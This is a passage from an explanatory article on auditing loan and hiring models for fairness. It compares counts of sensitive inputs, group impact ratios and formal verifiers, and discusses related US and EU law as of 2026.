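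r₁ − r₂ = (E₁[f(x, 1)] − E₁[f(x, 2)]) + (E₁[f(x, 2)] − E₂[f(x, 2)])

The first bracket, the direct part, is the average effect of changing only the protected attribute within group 1. The second, the composition part, applies the same rule to both groups, so it can differ from zero only if the groups' other features differ. Economists use a similar formula, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to analyse wage gaps.

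Now let g be the share of group 1 who would lose their approval if their attribute changed, and h the share who would gain one. Then

direct part = g − h

sensitive share of group 1 = g + h

The size of the direct part therefore can't exceed the sensitive share of group 1. The composition part doesn't depend on g or h, so the sensitive share doesn't limit it.

The loan model can illustrate this with race codes 1 and 2. It refuses applicants with code 1 only if they are at least 50 and have incomes below 300. With code 2, it refuses everyone of that age with an income below 600. Suppose a lender's applicants are distributed like this:

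| Race code | 50 or over, income below 300 | 50 or over, income 300 to below 600 | Everyone else | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 65% | 65% |

The gap is 25 percentage points. If code 1 were changed to code 2, 10% of the first group would lose their approval, so the direct part is 10 points. If the model treated everyone as code 2, it would approve 80% of the first group and 65% of the second, so the composition part is 15 points.

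The calculation can also start from the other group. Changing code 2 to code 1 would gain approval for 15% of the second group, which gives a direct part of 15 points and leaves 10 for composition. Both versions are correct, so an auditor who reports a direct part has to specify which group the calculation starts from.

The two parts can also offset each other. Suppose 35% of the applicants with code 1 are in the poorest column and 5% are in the next. The model then approves 65% of both groups, so a group audit finds no gap. But 15% of the applicants with code 2 are denied loans they would get if their code were 1.

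Even when the groups have identical features, the attribute can change decisions in opposite directions, and these changes can cancel out in the difference between groups. For example, if half of each sex earns less than 500, a model that approves men with incomes below 500 and women with incomes of 500 or more approves 50% of both. Every applicant's decision depends on sex, but the direct part of the difference is zero. This also happens to a lesser degree in trained models. In one of the census networks that Baluta and colleagues tested, changing female to male altered the prediction for 11% of inputs, but the average effect was only 7 percentage points because some predictions rose and others fell.

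### When the count limits the direct part

The limit holds only if the auditor weights the inputs by how common they are in the group. The sensitive share can be far higher or lower if all inputs are weighted equally. The auditor also has to count every changed decision, and a confidence threshold or a score gap can leave some out. The limit still holds with a tolerance, which can only add sensitive inputs.

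If the attribute has more than two values, the limit becomes looser. In the table, 35% of the applicants with code 2 are sensitive, because changing their code to 3 or 4 would also get those in the poorest column approved. Changing it to 1 would alter the decision for only 15%. An auditor who wants to explain the gap between two particular groups should allow only changes between those two values.

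The composition part is at most the total variation distance between the groups' features, which is the smallest share of one group whose features would have to change for the two distributions to match. This distance is 15% for the three columns of the table. The whole gap is therefore at most the sensitive share of one group plus this distance.

The same arithmetic works for equalized odds if the auditor restricts both groups to people with the same true outcome. Among applicants who would repay, for example, the part of the gap that comes from the model's direct use of the protected attribute can be no larger than the share of one group's repayers whose decision depends on that attribute. A count over the whole input space can't give this share, because the trees contain no information about who repays.

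### Opposite results for the same model

If income and age are uniform in every race group, the loan model approves 84.9% of applicants with race codes 0 and 1, 69.7% of those with code 2, and everyone with codes 3 and 4. The impact ratio for code 2, its approval rate divided by the highest one, is about 0.70. All groups have the same distribution of income and age, so the gaps consist entirely of the direct part.

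Even here, the sensitive share doesn't show which group is worse off, because it is 30.3% for every race code. For code 2, every sensitive input is a refusal. For codes 0 and 1, half are refusals and the other half are approvals that a change to code 2 would reverse. For codes 3 and 4, all are approvals.

Suppose that all of a lender's applicants are under 50. The model approves them all, so the impact ratio is 1, but 30.3% of the input space is still sensitive. The weighted share for this lender's applicants is zero. If older people apply, that share could rise and the ratio could fall.

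Conversely, a model with no sensitive inputs can approve groups at different rates, even if it uses only one feature. Suppose it approves every applicant with an income of 500 or more and ignores everything else. If half of group 1 and 80% of group 2 have such incomes, the impact ratio is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The 30-point gap in approval rates comes entirely from composition, here the difference in incomes between the groups.

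So neither result implies the other. A model with a sensitive share of zero can still show any gap that the groups' other features can produce. The sensitive share can also be 100% when the impact ratio is 1, as in the model that treats men and women in opposite ways.

### Verifying group fairness for a population

A group audit usually works from a list of people. Formal methods can also verify group fairness, but instead of a list they need a population model, which describes how the features are distributed and how they relate to group membership. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such verifier, FairSquare. Its population model is a short program that generates random people.

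Their example is a hiring program that never reads an applicant's ethnicity. It hires anyone who attended one of the five top-ranked colleges or whose years of experience minus their college's rank exceeds −5. In the population model, members of the minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. The requirement is that the minority's hiring rate be more than 90% of everyone else's.

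FairSquare treats each probability as a volume in the space of random draws, weighted by how likely each point is. It proceeds as follows:

1. Translate the population model and the decision program into one logical formula.
2. Use an SMT solver to find a box in which every point satisfies the formula, such as a set of people outside the minority whom the program hires.
3. Calculate the weight of the box, which is easy because the draws are independent, and add it to a lower bound.
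4. Look for another box that doesn't overlap the earlier ones.

Similar lower bounds for the opposite events give upper bounds. FairSquare tightens both kinds of bound until they show whether the ratio is above or below 0.9. Here the upper bound on the ratio fell below 0.9, so the program failed. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the formula to multiply years of experience by five, and the new program passed.

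The repair is less convincing on closer inspection because much of the improvement comes from hiring nearly everyone. Suppose college ranks average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, as they do in a later version of this example. The original program then hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority, a ratio of 0.48. The repaired program hires about 87% and 82%, a ratio of 0.95. A count of sensitive inputs would be zero for both programs.

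The same paper also expresses individual fairness as a probability, requiring that two similar people get the same result with a probability above 1 − ε. This probability is a weighted count of pairs of inputs rather than of single inputs.

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, replaced the volume calculation with random sampling. Their tool, VeriFair, draws people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and compares the approval rates. VeriFair uses only the classifier's decisions, so the classifier's size affects only how long the classifier takes to run.

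VeriFair checks during sampling whether it has enough samples. Checking repeatedly and stopping when the results look convincing leads to errors more often than a formula for a fixed sample size suggests, so VeriFair uses adaptive concentration inequalities, which remain valid however often it checks. Themis also uses its running estimate to decide when to stop, but without this protection.

Bastani and colleagues used VeriFair to verify a neural network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with an error probability of at most one in ten billion. The largest network in the FairSquare benchmark had 37 parameters. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error probability this small requires only about 6.4 times as many samples as one of 5%. But VeriFair may never finish if the ratio lies exactly on the required limit, because no sample is large enough to determine which side it falls on.

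The error probability of one in ten billion covers only the sampling, and an error in the population model can matter far more. In the VeriFair version of the hiring example, men have 15 years of experience on average and women have 10, both with a standard deviation of 5. The program hires anyone with more than five years of experience or a degree from a top-five college. The ratio of women's to men's hiring rates is 0.86, which passes the 80% rule, a US guideline for hiring. If women's average experience were 8.5 years, the ratio would be 0.78 and the same program would fail.

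### Population models with dependent features

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) uses stochastic satisfiability, a form of logic in which some variables are true with a given probability. Its example is a decision tree for health insurance that uses income and fitness but not age. The tree first checks whether fitness is at least 0.61. People who reach that level need an income of at least 0.29, and everyone else needs at least 0.69.

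The result depends on whether the verifier uses the same distribution of income and fitness for both age groups. If it does, the tree selects 43% of each group. But only 1% of people aged 40 or over reach the fitness level, compared with 82% of younger people. When Justicia uses separate probabilities for each group, the tree selects 18% of the older group and 72% of the younger one. The first calculation leaves out the effect of the groups' composition, which is the only source of a difference when the tree doesn't use age.

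Justicia can calculate the rate for every group separately, including combined groups such as women of one race. The number of combined groups grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, so a faster version uses the solver to search for the groups with the highest and lowest rates. As printed, the algorithm for this version uses one set of feature probabilities for the whole population, so it would find no gap in the insurance example.

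Justicia's basic encoding also treats the other features as independent of each other within a group, unless the user adds constraints. The same team addressed this in a later tool, FVGM, presented in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022). FVGM describes the population with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each feature conditional on the features that influence it. It handles linear classifiers, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of features reaches a threshold. It works through the features one at a time and stores the probability of reaching each remaining total, so it never repeats a calculation.

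One example has four yes-or-no features, of which P is protected. The classifier approves if P + Q + R − S is at least 2. If the other features don't depend on P, it approves 55% of the group with P and 14% of the group without it. In a second version, Q is more common in the group with P, and the rates become 65% and about 11%. The decomposition attributes 44 points of this gap to P, measured in the group with P, and about 10 to the difference in Q. Removing P can only turn an approval into a rejection, so the share of that group whose decision depends on P is also 44%.

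In a more realistic example, age is the protected attribute. A trained linear classifier approves people for insurance if 9.37 × income + 9.75 × fitness − 0.34 × age group is at least 9.4, where age group is 1 for people aged 40 or over and 0 for younger people. It approves 24% of the older group and 86% of the younger one. The sensitive inputs are those where the income and fitness terms add up to between 9.4 and 9.74. If income and fitness were uniform between 0 and 1, about 3.5% of inputs would be sensitive. Unless applicants cluster in that range, most of the 62-point gap comes from income and fitness.

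VeriFair and FVGM can also measure path-specific causal fairness, which is closer to the count. The user names mediators, features such as a college degree through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the decision. In FVGM's version, the mediators keep the distribution of the most favoured group while the protected attribute changes. If every feature except the protected attribute is a mediator, the result for two groups is the direct part within the most favoured group, and it is at most that group's sensitive share.

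| Tool | Population model | How it finds the probabilities | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | program that draws random people | weighted volumes of boxes | ratio of approval rates, overall or among qualified people |
| VeriFair | program that draws random people | random sampling | the same ratios and path-specific causal fairness |
| Justicia | probabilities of yes-or-no features, usually by group | stochastic satisfiability | ratio and difference of approval rates, equalized odds |
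| FVGM | Bayesian network | table of partial sums | the same as Justicia, and path-specific causal fairness |

### Verifiers for tree ensembles and live systems

*Fairness Verification Method of Tree-based Model Based on Probabilistic Model Checking* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) presents FairVerify, which checks decision trees and ensembles against a data distribution and combined protected groups. The paper compares it with existing distribution-based verifiers, a label that Ghosh and colleagues use for FairSquare and VeriFair, so FairVerify appears to measure group fairness rather than sensitive pairs. If so, Naik and colleagues' statement that they know of no earlier quantitative work on fairness in tree ensembles holds only for individual fairness.

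Naik and colleagues say that model-counting ideas from group fairness do not carry over to sensitivity. This is probably because an approval rate is a weighted count of single inputs, while an input counts as sensitive only if changing its protected attribute gives a second input with a different result.

Counting methods are easier to adapt to measuring group differences than the reverse. BoxQTE lists the boxes of an ensemble, each with its decision. Adding up the probabilities of the approved boxes under one group's distribution gives that group's approval rate, without searching for partners. The number of boxes still limits this approach, and exact approval rates are no easier to compute than exact counts in the worst case. The ensembles that Ahmad and colleagues built from logic puzzles approve an input exactly when it solves the puzzle, so the approval rate under a uniform distribution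 would give the number of solutions.

Other research examines systems in use. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) covers monitors, which are programs that observe a system's decisions and estimate differences or ratios between the groups' acceptance probabilities. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also considers fairness at run time, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) concerns shields, which can override decisions as well as observe them. A monitor has the advantage of using data from real applicants instead of an assumed population, but it can detect a gap only after the decisions have affected people.

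### Whether changing one attribute captures discrimination

Both the count and the direct part rest on the idea that discrimination means a different decision for someone who is otherwise the same. Calzavara and colleagues adopt this definition partly because it requires neither a test set nor the true outcomes. This matters for minorities because representative data about them can be hard to collect.

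In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that a person's race cannot be switched while the rest of their life stays the same. Race is a social category, and belonging to one partly means facing particular neighbourhoods, schools, jobs and expectations. A comparison that holds these fixed, she argues, reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. On her view, a claim of discrimination is also a moral judgement about how an action treats people given what their category means in that society, and measuring a "treatment effect" of race cannot replace that judgement.

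A defender of the count can reply that changing race in the loan model, unlike in life, is a clear operation, because race there is a code from 0 to 4. If the decision changes too, the model used the code. This reply supports the count as a description of the model, but it doesn't explain what a count of zero means. Models often reconstruct attributes such as race or gender from other features even when developers withhold them, as Bastani and colleagues point out. For such a model, the count is zero and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies in full.

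Counterfactual fairness tries to repair the comparison by letting other features change along with the attribute. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), two years before Kohler-Hausmann's article. Their method needs a causal model of how the protected attribute influences the other features, and it has three steps:

1. From a person's record, infer the background factors that don't depend on the protected attribute.
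2. Set the attribute to another value and recalculate every feature that it influences.
3. Check whether the distribution of the prediction stays the same.

The model that approves incomes of 500 or more can violate counterfactual fairness even though it has no sensitive inputs. If pay discrimination makes everyone in group 1 earn 150 less than they would in group 2, a group 1 applicant who earns 450 would have earned 600 in group 2. The model rejects this applicant but would approve the same person in group 2. In the decomposition, the causal model counts some or all of the composition part as part of the effect of the attribute.

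How much it moves depends on assumptions that data alone can't settle. Two causal models can fit the same records equally well and give different estimates of what a person would have earned. Kohler-Hausmann's objection also still applies, because the method changes race as if it were a separate cause. She and Lily Hu make this case against causal models in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), arguing that many features linked to sex are part of what sex means socially, so a diagram that shows them as effects of sex misdescribes the category.

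For an auditor, the objection weakens the evidence from a low count more than the evidence from a high one. A high count still shows that the model relies on the attribute, whatever the attribute means. That reliance is not necessarily wrong, since a developer may use the attribute to correct for unfairness elsewhere in the data.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Suppose the lender with the income-only model wants equal approval rates. In group 1, 50% of applicants have incomes of 500 or more and 80% have at least 350. The lender can lower the threshold for group 1 to 350 and keep it at 500 for group 2. The model then approves 80% of each group, and the impact ratio rises from 0.625 to 1. But 30% of group 1 are now sensitive, because the model would refuse them if they belonged to group 2.

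This happens because the direct and composition parts of the decomposition must add up to zero when the approval rates are equal. The sensitive share of group 1 is therefore at least as large as the composition part, which is 30 points here. To equalize the rates without sensitive inputs, the lender would need a different rule, perhaps one based on features that both groups share equally. Such a rule may be much less accurate.

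Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that the same egalitarian concerns can motivate both kinds of fairness, and that the apparent conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly, not from the principles. Fair treatment depends on why the groups differ. If lower incomes in group 1 result from injustice, an applicant in that group with an income of 450 may deserve the same treatment as one in the other group with 600. The broad definition of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues allows this, because their metric may treat these two people as similar.

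Under the earlier assumption that group 1 loses 150 in pay, the model with two thresholds satisfies counterfactual fairness exactly. An applicant from group 1 passes with an income of 350, and the same person in group 2 would have earned 500 and also passed. Counterfactual fairness therefore favours the model with two thresholds, whereas the count favours the model with one. If the difference in incomes had nothing to do with injustice, the case for two thresholds would be much weaker, although the sensitive share and the impact ratio would be the same.

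Even if Binns is right, a lender that has fixed the features and decided which applicants count as similar may still be unable to satisfy both requirements with a useful model. He argues that these earlier choices need a justification and that neither measure provides one.

He also separates individual fairness from the older legal idea of individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to consider each case on its own merits. A statistical model can't fully do this, because its predictions about a person are based on what happened to others with similar records. An applicant with an irregular income but a secure inheritance may get the same refusal as everyone else with that income. The model satisfies the strict form of individual fairness even though its decision leaves out a fact that a loan officer might have considered decisive.

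## What each kind of audit requires in practice

A count requires the model's trees, while a group audit requires records of the people the model is used on, and different organisations often hold the two. An employer that buys a hiring tool has the job applicants' records but may not have the trees. Those are held by the company that sells the tool, which may never see the applicants.

| | Count of sensitive inputs | Group audit |
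|---|---|---|
| Model | all thresholds and leaf values, and the score needed for approval | not needed if the decisions are on record |
| Protected attribute | must be an input to the model | must be known for each person |
| Data about people | none | decisions for enough people in every group, and true outcomes for equalized odds |
| Choices to make | range of each feature, tolerance, confidence threshold or score gap | time period and groups to compare |
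| Result | share or number of possible inputs | difference or ratio between groups' rates |

The auditor needs the lender's cut-off as well as the trees, because a lender can choose its own. The loan model approves applicants with a predicted probability above 0.5, and race can change the decision for 30.3% of inputs. If the lender requires 0.6 instead, the share drops to zero, because the model then rejects every applicant aged 50 or over with an income below 600. At 0.65 the share is 40%, because race then decides the outcome for everyone with an income of 600 or more. The auditor also needs any rules that the lender applies before or after the model, such as a minimum income. A group audit based on final decisions already reflects the cut-off, these rules and any cases where staff overruled the model.

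### Small groups and missing group labels

Suppose a lender approves 360 of 400 applicants with race code 1 and 26 of 40 with code 2. The approval rates are 90% and 65%, as in the earlier example, and the impact ratio is 0.72. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from

ratio × e^(−1.96 · SE) to ratio × e^(1.96 · SE), with SE = √( (1 − r₁)/a₁ + (1 − r₂)/a₂ )

where r₁ and r₂ are the approval rates and a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of people approved. Here SE is √(0.1/360 + 0.35/26), or 0.117, and the interval is 0.57 to 0.91. That is too wide to show whether the underlying ratio is above or below 0.8, the level in the 80% rule. Just three more approvals in the smaller group would have raised the measured ratio to 0.81.

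Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 40 applicants with code 2, so adding more people with code 1 would hardly narrow the interval. With ten times as many applicants in both groups and the same rates, the interval would be narrower, from 0.67 to 0.78. The auditor needs the interval only when treating the applicants as a sample of the people who might apply. If the auditor only wants to describe last year's decisions, the ratio is exactly 0.72. An exact count over the input space has no sampling error, however small a group is.

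Many lenders don't know their applicants' race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, limits the collection of some protected information but requires it in certain cases for monitoring. Where the information is missing, an auditor may estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose 10% of the people labelled as code 1 really have code 2, and 30% of those labelled as code 2 really have code 1. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to the decisions, the measured approval rates are 87.5% and 72.5%. The impact ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.83, which passes the 80% rule.

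The US government is also collecting less of this information. In May 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that drops denial reasons and detailed race and ethnicity categories from the data on small-business lending. In December, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, as described in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports could show where a closer look was worthwhile, although they could not be used to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio because they cover employees, not applicants.

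### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. For example, requiring employees to lift 100 pounds may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if the business needs it, according to the law firm Parsons Behle (2026). The disparate impact doctrine dates to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, as the human resources association SHRM notes.

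The four-fifths guideline, or 80% rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on few people. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can still defend its selection method as related to the job.

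A sensitive pair for race is evidence of disparate treatment, while a claim of disparate impact usually starts with a low impact ratio.

### Models that never receive the protected attribute

The ban on disparate treatment gives lenders and employers a strong reason to keep race and sex out of their models. If a model leaves these attributes out, their count is zero, and an auditor can confirm this from the list of features without running a counter.

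Age is an exception in US credit. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, provided that it doesn't give a less favourable value to applicants aged 62 or over. A counter could test a condition like this. In the loan model, 9.3% of inputs describe someone aged 62 or over whom the model refuses but would approve at a younger age. But the condition concerns the score rather than the decision, and the loan model does even worse there, because it gives every applicant aged 50 or over a lower score than an otherwise identical applicant under 50.

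For race and sex, an auditor could instead count over suspected proxies. Naik and colleagues define their count for any set of features, so the auditor could treat postcode as protected. The result would be the share of inputs for which a different postcode can change the decision. It would not separate the postcode's connection with race from any legitimate reason for using it. The same problem arises with income, which a lender has an obvious reason to consider. Treating income as protected in the loan model makes 30.3% of inputs sensitive, by coincidence the same share as for race.

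The result also depends on how many proxies the auditor lists. If the listed features may change freely, adding another can raise the sensitive share but never lower it. Once the list includes every feature, the share is 100% for any model that doesn't give everyone the same decision.

It would be more informative to compare only districts with similar incomes but different racial make-up, and count how often switching between them changes the decision. This requires census data about the districts but no data about the applicants. The comparison could be useful in Illinois, where amendments to the state's Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. They prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) and specifically bar employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. A positive count would show that the model relies on the ZIP code, but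 the auditor would still have to rule out reasons other than race, such as commuting distance.

This approach works only for proxies that the auditor suspects. A model can also combine many features that each reveal little about race. To find such combinations, an auditor could train a second model to predict race from the same features, but that requires data on people whose race is known. Counting then loses its main practical advantage, and the auditor could use the same data for a group audit.

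### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require that commercial products undergo such audits and that the audits be published.

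The law requires a group audit. Under the city's rules of April 2023, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratios compare the groups' selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates if the tool produces a score.

An impact ratio based on how many people score above the median can miss a gap that matters to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

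The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids very unreliable ratios but may leave the smallest groups without a result. The ratios exclude candidates whose sex or race is unknown, though the audit must state how many there are. The rules set no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit.

In the law's first months, 18 of the 391 employers covered in *Null Compliance* had posted audits and 13 had posted notices for candidates. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool, and those with poor results have a reason to conclude that it doesn't. Because employers have this freedom, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

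The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations. Cunningham and Witt describe the law as still in effect in August 2026.

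A count of sensitive inputs would not satisfy Local Law 144. The audit the law requires can show that a tool selects fewer women, but not whether the tool uses sex to do so.

### US and EU rules in late 2026

In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

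Group audits still matter for many lenders because disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The federal change mainly affects credit cards, personal loans and most car loans, and it faces two lawsuits. Fair-housing groups and two firms that analyse lending for bias filed one in Washington in May (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Two community organisations filed the other in Massachusetts in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

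Where the law prohibits only disparate treatment, the legal test is close to what a count measures, which is whether the model decides differently because of race. But the same law gives lenders a reason to leave race out of the model, so the result is usually known in advance. The rule also bars lenders from using race, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which some lenders had used to reduce gaps between groups.

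The federal government has changed its position on disparate impact in employment, but Congress hasn't changed the statute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion would require people who bring a claim to show that a specific hiring practice caused the unequal outcome, and to identify an equally effective alternative that causes less inequality. The law firm Littler notes that people can still bring both disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims under federal and state law. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths guideline. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that the commission had not yet issued one.

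An impact ratio alone would not meet the opinion's standard, because it doesn't identify the cause of a gap. If the model uses the protected attribute, the direct part of the gap shows how much that use contributes. If the model doesn't use it, the claimant could compare the model with an alternative version, such as one trained without a suspected proxy. An equally accurate alternative with a smaller gap would support both parts of the claim. The comparison requires applicants' data and access to the model or its training data, but not a count of sensitive inputs.

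The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Developers will then have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. The Act does not prescribe an impact ratio or a count of the inputs on which a decision depends on a protected attribute.

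Developers have their own trees, so they could include a count in this documentation. For a group audit they also need data about people. The amendment makes this easier by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### A limit of 1% of the input space

Naik and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a regulator requires a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, and a lender uses XCount to show that its model complies. The researchers thank analysts at the State Bank of India for discussions, and the bank's foundation supports their work, but their experiments use public datasets, not the bank's models.

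XCount's estimate has a permitted error, so an estimate too close to the 1% limit can't show whether the model complies. With a relative error of at most 10%, the lender can claim compliance if the estimate is 0.9% or less, and the regulator can reject the model if it is above 1.1%. If the estimate falls between these values, the lender would have to run XCount again with a smaller permitted error. Reducing the error to 1% would narrow the uncertain range to between 0.99% and 1.01%, but would raise the maximum number of cells in XCount's sample from about 6,600 to 658,000.

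The regulator would also have to control how often the lender runs the test. If the guarantee may fail in 10% of runs, a model above the limit could pass in up to one run in ten. A lender that ran the test ten times and submitted only the lowest estimate would have up to a 65% chance of getting such a model through. Reducing the failure probability to 0.1% would lower this chance to 1% and less than double the sample limit.

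A more serious problem is that a lender can change the percentage without changing any decisions. XCount counts cells, so a natural way to get a percentage is to divide its result by the total number of cells. In the loan model, race changes the decision in 6 of 18 cells, or 33%. Suppose the developer adds splits at 12 incomes above 600 and 12 ages below 50, with leaf values too small to affect any decision. The model now has 630 cells, of which the same number, 6, are sensitive, so the share falls to 0.95% and the model would pass.

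Naik and colleagues combined the thresholds of several models for their comparisons, but doing so wouldn't prevent this manipulation, because the combined set would include the added splits. A regulator could instead prescribe a fixed set of thresholds for reporting, but the models' own thresholds would rarely match it, so some prescribed cells would be only partly sensitive.

Measuring volume, as BoxQTE does, removes the effect of extra splits, but the lender could still lower the share by declaring wider feature ranges. Declaring a maximum income of 30,300 would bring the loan model's share to just under 1%. The regulator would have to set the ranges too, or require a share weighted by actual applicants. The weighted share would also be closer to what a limit is meant to control.

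Even a well-defined limit would fit poorly with the law on race. The ban on disparate treatment makes no exception for a small percentage of cases, so an applicant a lender refuses because of race has a claim, however rare such refusals are. A limit above zero makes more sense for an attribute the model may lawfully use, such as age in credit scoring.
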